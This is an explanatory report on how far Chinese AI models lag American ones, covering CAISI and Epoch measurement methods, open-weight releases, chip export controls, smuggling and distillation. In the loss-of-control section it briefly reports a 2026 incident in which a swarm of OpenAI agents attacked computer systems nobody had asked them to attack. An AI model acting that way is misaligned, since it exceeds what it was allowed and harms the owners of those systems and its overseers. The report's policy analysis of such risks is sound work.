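# Including China in global AI governance: the US-China capability gap and whether a lag of months changes the risk

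## What is being argued about?

Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about whether international rules for advanced AI can work if China stays outside them. Much of the disagreement depends on how far China's AI models, the second most capable in the world, lag behind those of the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a common scale, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Some people infer from so short a lag that an agreement without China would achieve nothing. Others think the lag gives time to prepare for a dangerous technology before it spreads.

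The lag became a political question in 2026. Until July, American policymakers and AI executives took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Then Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3, which beat the newest American models in one set of coding tests. Two months later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. President Trump rejected the idea and said he wanted to keep the lead over China because "whoever wins AI, wins" (Lim and Wen, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, 2026). Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough for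 the US to slow down, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer.

### Frontier, open-weight and closed models

An AI model such as GPT, Claude or Kimi is an enormous collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the model processes vast amounts of text while an algorithm adjusts these numbers, until the model can write, program and answer questions. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date. Models don't stay at the frontier for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023, and by August 2025 the smallest version of GPT-5 scored well above it on Epoch AI's scale.

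The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and answers customers' requests from there, so it can watch for misuse, refuse a request or cut off an account. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own machines and train it further, including to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall it. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too large for any home computer, but companies with spare servers can host such a model and rent it out.

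Many people say "open source" when they mean open-weight. The Stanford computer scientist James Landay objects to this in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. An open-source model should come with enough code and information for outsiders to study how its developers made it, while an open-weight release can leave the training data and the model's history unknown. The spread of dangerous abilities depends on the release of the weights.

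Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed. In Epoch AI's list of scored models, DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 are labeled "open weights", while GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are available only as a service. American companies publish the weights of some models, but not their best ones. On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which scored about 140, and two days later it released the closed GPT-5, which scored 150.

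Money explains a good part of the split. American developers charge for subscriptions, licences and usage, as DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) points out, and a company with the best product has little reason to give it away. Chinese developers are short of computing power because US export controls limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it could not serve them all. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that releasing the weights lets such a company use computing capacity that other firms have already paid for, while still selling its own service.

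Chinese state policy points the same way, and the chip controls may have strengthened it. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often programmers made working copies of software projects related to language models. Around major US policy events, the weekly number of copies rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The study presents this only as a correlation. Beijing was already encouraging open and collaborative innovation in 2015, well before the broad chip controls of 2022, so the controls can't be the only explanation.

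The split is not permanent either. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported that Alibaba and Z.ai were keeping some of their new models closed because they needed revenue. Thorbecke, in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*, replied that Alibaba's shift did not yet represent the wider Chinese industry, and that the labs could lose more than they gained by giving up openness. Events so far support Thorbecke. By late November, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), Moonshot had released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was the highest-ranked Chinese model at the time. Still, openness suits a company that is trying to displace a leader, so a Chinese lab that took the lead might well start keeping its models closed, like the American labs.

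### Gap, lag and catch-up time

People mean different things when they say "China is six months behind." Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on a test today and the follower's best scores 88. The capability gap, the difference in ability at the same moment, is 12 points. If the leader reached 88 six months ago, the lag is six months. The catch-up time is how long the follower will need to reach 100, which is eight months if it gains 1.5 points a month and four months if it gains three. In either case, the follower will have drawn level by then only if the leader hasn't improved in the meantime.

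The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. To convert that 18-point gap into a lag in months, one has to find out when an American model last scored 47 on the same version of the test.

Catch-up time is even harder to estimate, because it is a forecast. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's analysis, put the lag of Kimi K3 at 4.4 to 5.3 months. It also forecast that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the top American model on that scale, 8.6 to 11 months after its April release. Counted from mid-July, when Kimi K3 appeared, the same forecasts leave about five to eight months, so much of the difference between the lag and the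 catch-up time comes from the choice of starting date.

The answer also depends on what the leader does. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader has already worked out. As the follower gets closer, there is less left to pick up, so it slows down. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind draws 81% of its initial progress from the leader and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. With as much computing power as the leader, the same follower would need 4.4 months. These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates for the United States and China, but they show that catch-up time can be longer or shorter than the lag.

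The lag also differs by ability. Kimi K3 came out ahead in tests of web-page coding, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American government testing institutes, found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. The cyber lag is the relevant one for assessing the risk of cyberattacks, whatever the overall lag is.

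### Three dangers that people run together

One fear is that a rival state gains a military or economic advantage. Anthropic framed the issue this way in May 2026, when it argued that democracies must lead in both the development and the deployment of AI. On this view, what matters is who is ahead and whether that side can turn a lead of a few months into a lasting advantage. It is far from obvious that it can. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances should be left out of the analysis. A lead in models could matter a great deal if the leader also has many more chips to run them on, but rather little if the rival has the same capability within months.

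Another fear is proliferation, the spread of a dangerous ability from the few who first have it to other states, groups and individuals. The usual examples are help with cyberattacks and with biological weapons. This danger depends on the absolute level of ability that people can get without safeguards, not on who is ahead, but the lag helps determine when they can get it. If the best Chinese models are open-weight, an ability that appears in a closed American model may be free to download after about the length of the lag, and the months in between are the time available to prepare. That time may differ from the published lag, because developers sometimes hold back a finished model for months before releasing it, and a thief could take the weights of a closed model at any point.

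The fear about loss of control is that an AI system will pursue goals its developers did not intend and that they will be unable to stop it. This can happen wherever people build a sufficiently capable system, and the leading country's laboratories will build one first. Amodei points to an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. OpenAI is American, and the US lead over China did not prevent the attack. A lead reduces this danger only if the leading country uses it to go slower and do more safety work than it would dare with a rival close behind.

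The remedies differ as well. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model for an attack depends on its safeguards, while keeping control of the model depends on training it carefully, looking inside it and being willing to hold it back. Some policies reduce one danger but increase another. If American companies race to widen their lead, they may strengthen their country's position against China but raise the chance of an accident at home. A pause by the United States alone could lower that chance but weaken its position.

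### The two claims

The first claim, the futility claim, is that *a short lag makes an agreement without China useless*. The argument is that if the United States and its allies agree to keep their companies below some dangerous level of ability, Chinese companies, which have agreed to nothing, will reach that level a few months after the Americans would have. The limit would then delay the danger by only those months and leave China ahead. This depends on Chinese companies keeping up their speed without an American frontier to follow, and some analysts doubt that they would. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind now but would be 13 or 14 behind if it could not draw on American advances. Part of that help comes through distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. The article concludes that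 the United States could regulate its own companies without necessarily needing a deal with Beijing.

The second claim, the head-start claim, is that *even a short lag gives a useful safety benefit*. When a new ability appears in a closed model, its developer can warn people, and defenders can use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. The claim holds only if someone does this work and the lag is long enough for it. Repairing one known software flaw may take days, but making progress on loss of control takes longer. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce that risk, but the average lag is much shorter.

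The two claims are compatible. Months can be valuable even if an agreement that buys only months is useless, because people usually want an agreement to do more than that. One proposal that Gan examines would have the United States and China pause frontier development for five years. Someone can believe that seven months is plenty for repairing software but far too little to support a five-year pause. Amodei's position is close to this. He wants to keep the lead as large as possible and use it to slow down, and he also wants the United States to seek coordination with China. Including China would create another problem, because each side would need a long enough response window, which is the time it has to detect and answer a secret advance by the other before that advance becomes decisive.

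ChinaTalk rejects the futility claim, and its argument is consistent with the head-start claim. On that view, the lead is useful and the United States can act alone. Someone could just as coherently take the opposite position on both claims, believing that hospitals and water companies will never repair their systems within a few months and that Chinese developers will keep advancing whatever Americans do. That person would see the lead as false comfort and think only an agreement with China is worth having.

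It is also possible to reject both. Someone whose main fear is loss of control may expect it to happen first in the most advanced laboratories, which are American. On that view, rules that bind only American companies would remove much of the near-term danger, whether or not China signed. China's lag would protect nobody, because the accident would start in the country that is ahead.

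## How far behind are Chinese models, and how is that measured?

Both claims depend on the length of the lag, and published figures for 2026 run from under two months to nine. The latest figures are close to each other. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a December 2026 podcast episode from a career-advice organisation, puts the best Chinese models level with American models from six and a half months earlier, and ChinaTalk's figure is six or seven months. Six to seven months is a fair estimate for the end of 2026. Most of the other figures differ because of method rather than error. People pick different tests, compare different models and convert scores into months by different rules, and any of these choices can move the answer by several months.

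### Treating models like exam candidates

The US government's estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Department of Commerce. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made R1, released the open-weight model V4 Pro on April 24, 2026. A week later, CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind leading US models.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Developers can train a model on public test questions, by accident or on purpose, so CAISI included two held-out benchmarks, whose tasks are not public. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The other is a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outsiders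 may have seen.

A plain average of the nine scores would treat a point on an easy test like a point on a hard one. CAISI uses item response theory instead. This method comes from educational testing, and it estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question at the same time. Here the students are AI models. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

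P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. As its ability rises above the difficulty, its chance of success rises towards 1 along an S-shaped logistic curve. Statisticians call this the one-parameter model because tasks differ only in difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting the five fields equally. Because the fit also estimates difficulty, it can place models from different years on one scale even if they were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

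CAISI then scales the scores so that every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each give or take 28. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had roughly 12.5 times the odds (3 to the power of 460/200). GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and 58% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) equates 400 points with ten times the odds, which would make the factor 14. The two factors differ only because of rounding, since 200 points then multiply the odds by 3.16 instead of 3.

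The factor applies to a single task. The difference looks smaller over a whole test because every test contains some tasks that both models solve and some that neither can. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a collection of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro 32%, so the odds of success calculated from those totals differ by a factor of about five.

In CAISI's results, V4 Pro matched the American model GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. GPT-5.5 came out one day before V4 Pro, so American developers had gained roughly the whole 460 points in those eight months. At that pace, the odds of a model solving a given task triple about every four months, so an eight-month lag corresponds to a large difference in what the models can do.

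### Is CAISI's estimate fair?

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, a news article about the result, says that CAISI probably has a political agenda of its own. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes the office as a key part of efforts to secure American leadership in AI. That role might tempt CAISI to choose tests on which Chinese models do badly.

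CAISI chose its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. It ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked for errors by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. When it evaluated GLM-5.2 in the summer, it used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, because scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. The most convincing support comes from outside the government. Epoch AI also found that V4 Pro and GPT-5 perform similarly, scoring them at 149.2 and 150.0 on its own index.

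Another complaint is that nobody outside CAISI can reproduce the result. The Russian article *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (takoekino.pro, 2026) points out that two of the nine tests are closed and claims that the largest gaps are on those two. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, because its tasks are kept private so that they stay out of training data. But the largest gap is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI lists as a public benchmark. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's 32% there from only part of the puzzles, so the exact figure is less certain. The article also objects that CAISI filtered models by price, which left only one American model to compare, the small GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI applied that filter only when it compared costs, so it doesn't affect the estimated lag.

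The weighting deserves more criticism than it has received. For V4 Pro, cyber and abstract reasoning each count for a fifth of the result, though each is measured by a single test, while three mathematics tests share another fifth. V4 Pro did badly on both single tests (on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it scored 46% against 79% for GPT-5.5) and nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics. Someone who cares more about mathematics than about hacking could reasonably give mathematics more weight and get a shorter lag.

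The fields tested have also changed. In July, CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025, a lag of about six months. The results include no test of abstract reasoning, so some of the apparent narrowing from eight months to six may come from dropping a field in which Chinese models were weak.

Eight months probably also overstates the lag for China as a whole. On Epoch's scale, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (151.0) and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 (150.9), both released earlier in April, score slightly above V4 Pro, though the margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain. Kimi K2.6 was only five to six months behind when it came out.

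### Epoch AI's index, and how eight points become four months or seven

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also uses item response theory, but draws on a larger and looser collection of benchmark scores. scaling01 explains that each benchmark is rated both for difficulty and for how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

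Epoch AI calculates the lag for each day by taking the best Chinese model available and counting back to the last time the leading American model was no better. From 2023 to late 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in the spring of 2024, because no Chinese model beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, until May 2024.

This calculation treats scores within one point of each other as equal, which can change the measured lag by months. In Epoch's later figures, DeepSeek's updated R1, from May 2025, scores 142.0, and OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scores 142.7. That R1 was still the best Chinese model on July 24, 2025. If it had not caught up with o1, China was seven months behind on that day. If the two were equal, the lag was less than four months, counted from the end of March 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly beat both.

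For open-weight models, Epoch AI used a more generous rule. It redrew its benchmark data at random many times, recalculated the scores each time, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if the model scored higher in at least 5% of the draws. Between January 1 and May 28, 2026, the average lag by this rule was four months, and the average gap was eight points.

These two results seem inconsistent. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that rate, a rise of eight points takes nearly seven months.

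The generous rule explains most of the difference. When Epoch requires the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with, the average lag grows from four months to six. Uneven progress probably explains the rest. The American frontier hardly moved between August and October 2025, then rose by almost nine points between mid-November and late April, so a steady 14 points a year does not describe the period well. Epoch compares the eight points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

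Which conversion to use depends on the purpose. The generous rule makes sense for someone preparing for when a dangerous ability might be free to download, because they need the earliest plausible date. Six or seven months is the better guess of how far behind the models actually are. Epoch says its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading American developers don't always release their most capable models.

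Open-weight models are also not quite the same group as Chinese models. Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag at three months from January 2023 to October 2025, less than half its average for Chinese models over almost the same period. The open-weight figure is lower partly because of the generous rule and partly because Meta, an American company, was then publishing the weights of strong models. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1-405B had 129 points, while the best Chinese model had about 125.

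### Percentages and rankings

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which sounds much smaller than a lag in months. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026, and *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (Korea Times, 2026) cites Stanford's institute for AI among those who think China appears to be erasing the lead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, measured a gap of 9% in May and 6% in June, down from 10 to 15% over the preceding year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% by October.

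A percentage gap between scores means little without the scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro is 37% below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale and 6% below it on Epoch's, although both groups match V4 Pro with GPT-5. The percentages differ because the scales have different starting points. On Epoch's, a weak Chinese model from June 2023 already has about 90 points, so any difference near the top is a small share of the total. A small percentage gap can therefore go with a long lag. For nearly all of March 2026, the month of Stanford's 2.7% figure, the best Chinese model on Epoch's list was Kimi K2.5, which scores below GPT-5 from the previous August, so China was at least seven months behind.

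Tests with a maximum score can also make the gap seem to shrink. Once the leader solves nine tasks out of ten, its score can't rise much further, so a follower can narrow the gap without improving any faster. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a blog post from June 2026, redrew a popular chart in which the open-weight lag had suddenly collapsed. The original chart used Artificial Analysis' index, which runs from 0 to 100. On Epoch's index, which has no ceiling, the curve looked clearly different, and the author suspected that the bounded scale had caused the collapse.

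Rankings are even more misleading. Artificial Analysis placed Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September it was ninth, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released newer models. Several American companies work at about the same level, so a Chinese model can drop half a dozen places within weeks while the lag grows only by those weeks. The ranking exaggerated both how close China was in July and how much ground it had lost by September.

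The Artificial Analysis index also measures something narrower than general ability. scaling01 notes that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the index's weight, and regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. Kimi K3 trailed by 1.2 to 1.6 months on this index, far less than on Epoch's. The shorter lag may be the right figure for a company choosing a coding assistant, but it is less informative about ability in mathematics or science.

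Artificial Analysis also revises the index, and scores from different versions are not comparable. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, gives GLM-5.2 a score of 51 on version 4.1. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2* uses version 4.3, on which GLM-5.2 scores 39 and Claude Opus 5 scores 51. Comparing the two scores of 51 would wrongly suggest that GLM-5.2 had caught up with a model that scores 12 points higher on the same version. Tom's Hardware reports that Artificial Analysis changed its method again shortly before November 2026, and that Chinese models did somewhat worse on the added tests, one of which tracks how often a model makes things up. Some of the 18-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore reflects the change in tests.

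### Which tests, and which models

A single model's estimated lag can vary by half a year depending on the tests used. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. On Artificial Analysis' index, yaroslavvb found that it matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. CAISI's comparison puts the lag at six months. On Epoch's scale, GLM-5.2 falls between American models from October and November 2025, a lag of seven to eight months.

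Much of this comes from who chooses the tests. Companies publish the results that make them look good, and any company can prepare its models for a public test. On the private PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, which is hard to reconcile with Z.ai's claim. In its own report, DeepSeek rated V4 Pro as equal to American models that were about two months old, whereas CAISI found a lag of eight months. scaling01 reviewed the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3 and found that 24 covered vision and agent work and none was a serious test of mathematics.

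The Chinese models' scores do reflect some real ability. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, acknowledges some denial about how good the models look, but reports that AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release, although they could have used any American model. Speed and simplicity were part of the appeal, so their choice is evidence that the model is useful, not that it is as capable as the best models.

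The lag also depends on the subject. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model beat GPT-5, then three months old, by 93% to 92% on one set of high-school competition problems and came close on tests of general knowledge. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real faults in published programs, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 56% of the problems, while Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, solved 67%. The lag in this evaluation was therefore under three months on one mathematics test and more than five months on a coding test. The difference was larger on the hacking puzzles of Cybench, where Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73%.

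In these results, Chinese models do best on questions with a short answer and worse on agent tasks, where a model has to take many steps with tools and correct its own mistakes. US and Chinese models appear level in mathematics largely because the tests are easy. By April 2026, V4 Pro scored 96 to 97% on the three competitions that CAISI used, but even the small GPT-5.4 mini scored 90% or more, so these tests are now too easy to separate good models from excellent ones. On FrontierMath, a much harder test, scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cyber skills, compared with six months overall.

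All these comparisons use release dates, but a developer may have a model long before the public does. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, and Anthropic announced it for a restricted group on April 7. Claude Fable 5, which has about the same score on Epoch's scale, reached the public on June 9. The lag at that level of ability will look three and a half months longer if it is measured from staff access instead of public release.

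Mythos Preview does not change Kimi K3's lag, however, because Kimi K3 is weaker than American models that were already on sale in March. The lag would grow by however much longer OpenAI held those models before release than Moonshot held Kimi K3, but neither period is public. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month.

### The lag from 2023 to December 2026

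The table uses Epoch's scores as of September 1, 2026, and applies the same method to the whole period. For each Chinese model, it lists the American frontier models with the closest scores below and above its own. The true lag at the Chinese model's release should lie between the ages of those two models on that date.

| Chinese model | Released | Score | American models just below and above | Lag in months |
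|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | Nov 2023 | 117.0 | LLaMA-65B (Feb 2023), GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | 7.7–8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sep 2024 | 129.1 | GPT-4o (May 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 2024) | 3.0–4.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Jan 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini (Sep 2024), o1 (Dec 2024) | 1.1–4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Jul 2025 | 144.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025), o3 (Apr 2025) | 3.3–3.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 146.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025), o3 (Apr 2025) | 6.7–7.2 |
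| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 148.2 | o3-pro (Jun 2025), GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | 5.7–7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Apr 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro (Oct 2025), Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 2025) | 5.0–6.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 2025), GPT-5.2 Pro (Dec 2025) | 5.2–6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex (Feb 2026), GPT-5.4 Pro (Mar 2026) | 4.4–5.3 |

The ranges are wide where American companies released few models. The estimated lag for DeepSeek R1, which persuaded many people that China had caught up, ranges from one to four months because no American model scored between o1-mini and o1.

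Every figure in the table also measures China's lag at the release of a strong model, when the lag has just dropped. It then grows until the next strong Chinese model comes out. After R1 came out in January 2025, no Chinese model matched o1's score until late July, when o1 was seven months old. Epoch's seven-month average includes the days between releases, so it is longer than most lags at release. Commentators tend to write about the gap in the week of a big Chinese launch, when it is smallest.

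The lag has neither grown nor shrunk steadily since 2024. It was shortest around the end of 2024 and in the middle of 2025, roughly doubled by November 2025, and shrank again up to the release of Kimi K3. CAISI's chart from May 2026 showed the American lead widening, but The Decoder compared it with Artificial Analysis's index, on which the gap had stayed about the same. Two months later, many people thought the gap was vanishing. scaling01 fitted a straight line to the scores of each country's best models on Epoch's scale. This method smooths out the effect of release dates and gives a lag of 6.1 months in July 2026, with the lines never crossing in the future.

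The US lead appears to have grown in the autumn of 2026. In November, Tom's Hardware cited an Epoch estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and expected that the release of Claude Fable 5.2 had widened the gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above Z.ai's models by then, so the best Chinese model may have been somewhat closer. Tom's Hardware also mentions a projection of nine months. It starts from a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and assumes that distillation will become harder for Chinese developers.

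## Why is the lag months long, and could the United States make it longer?

The nine-month projection assumes that Americans can make it harder for Chinese developers to keep up. The US government has been trying since October 2022, when it first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, yet the lag at the end of 2026 is about the same as its average since 2023. Chinese developers have fewer chips, less money and weaker domestic hardware than their American rivals. They make up for much of this with published research, chips they rent abroad or smuggle in, and the outputs of American models. The United States can do little about the research, but in 2026 it began a serious attempt to cut off the rest.

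### What holds Chinese developers back

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the best ones come from the American company Nvidia. Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million, with the computing power of about 23 million H100s. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also put the computing power of Huawei's chips at about 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and expected 2% in 2027, although it assumed that Huawei would make more chips than Epoch AI expects.

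Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. US controls also keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer fits about half as many transistors into the same area. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

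Chinese developers have more computing power than these figures suggest, because they also use Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity, and estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion ChinaTalk analysis reached nearly the same total by estimating how much computing Chinese AI companies' work requires, though its author admitted to a lot of guessing. The United States has far more AI computing infrastructure, about ten times China's according to an estimate cited by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

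Chinese companies are also short of money. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, which averages roughly nine times Alibaba's annual figure per company.

Chinese chips are also harder to train on. DeepSeek postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which officials had encouraged it to use, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Beijing has made the shortage worse in the short run. In January 2026, Washington began to consider sales of Nvidia's fairly advanced H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. But the Chinese government required companies to seek approval before buying, and remarks by the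 US commerce secretary, cited in Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, suggest that Nvidia had sold no H200s there by the spring.

### What keeps them close

Much of what a follower needs is public or leaves with employees who change jobs. Abiri cites research that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China. A contract can stop employees from passing on a particular secret, but not from using what they have learned about building models. Chinese laboratories also have good ideas of their own. DeepSeek found a way to reduce the computing and memory that a central part of a model needs, and Z.ai and others have adopted it.

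Nobody has a good measurement of how much this affects the lag. ChinaTalk's estimate of how far behind China would be without American advances implies that all American help shortens the lag by about seven months. That help includes published work, and the United States could hardly stop publication without badly damaging its own research.

The help also includes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the computing power inside the country. Epoch AI counted the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, then scaled the count up, assuming that only about a quarter of the smuggling is discovered. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amounts they trade. The true figure could be anywhere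 from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

Renting chips abroad was simpler and, until November 2026, mostly legal. US rules covered the sale of a chip but not its remote use, so a Chinese company could train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly this way, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. If smuggled chips supply a third of the rest, about half of China's AI computing power would come from renting and smuggling, both of which the US government wants to stop.

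### How much does distillation help?

To distill another company's model, a developer sends it an enormous number of questions and collects its answers, along with the reasoning behind them where possible. Training on these helps mainly with post-training, in which developers teach a model to do particular tasks well. It cannot replace pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities and uses huge amounts of computing power.

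American developers say Chinese companies have been doing this on a large scale. Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic was attributing nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges to Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

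The US government backed the accusation on September 8. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They used resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide their locations. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and said it shortened their timelines significantly, but did not say by how many months.

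Some of the details don't fit such a strong conclusion. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. But Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so Moonshot must have done most of the pretraining already. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, half a year after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but then their dates are wrong.

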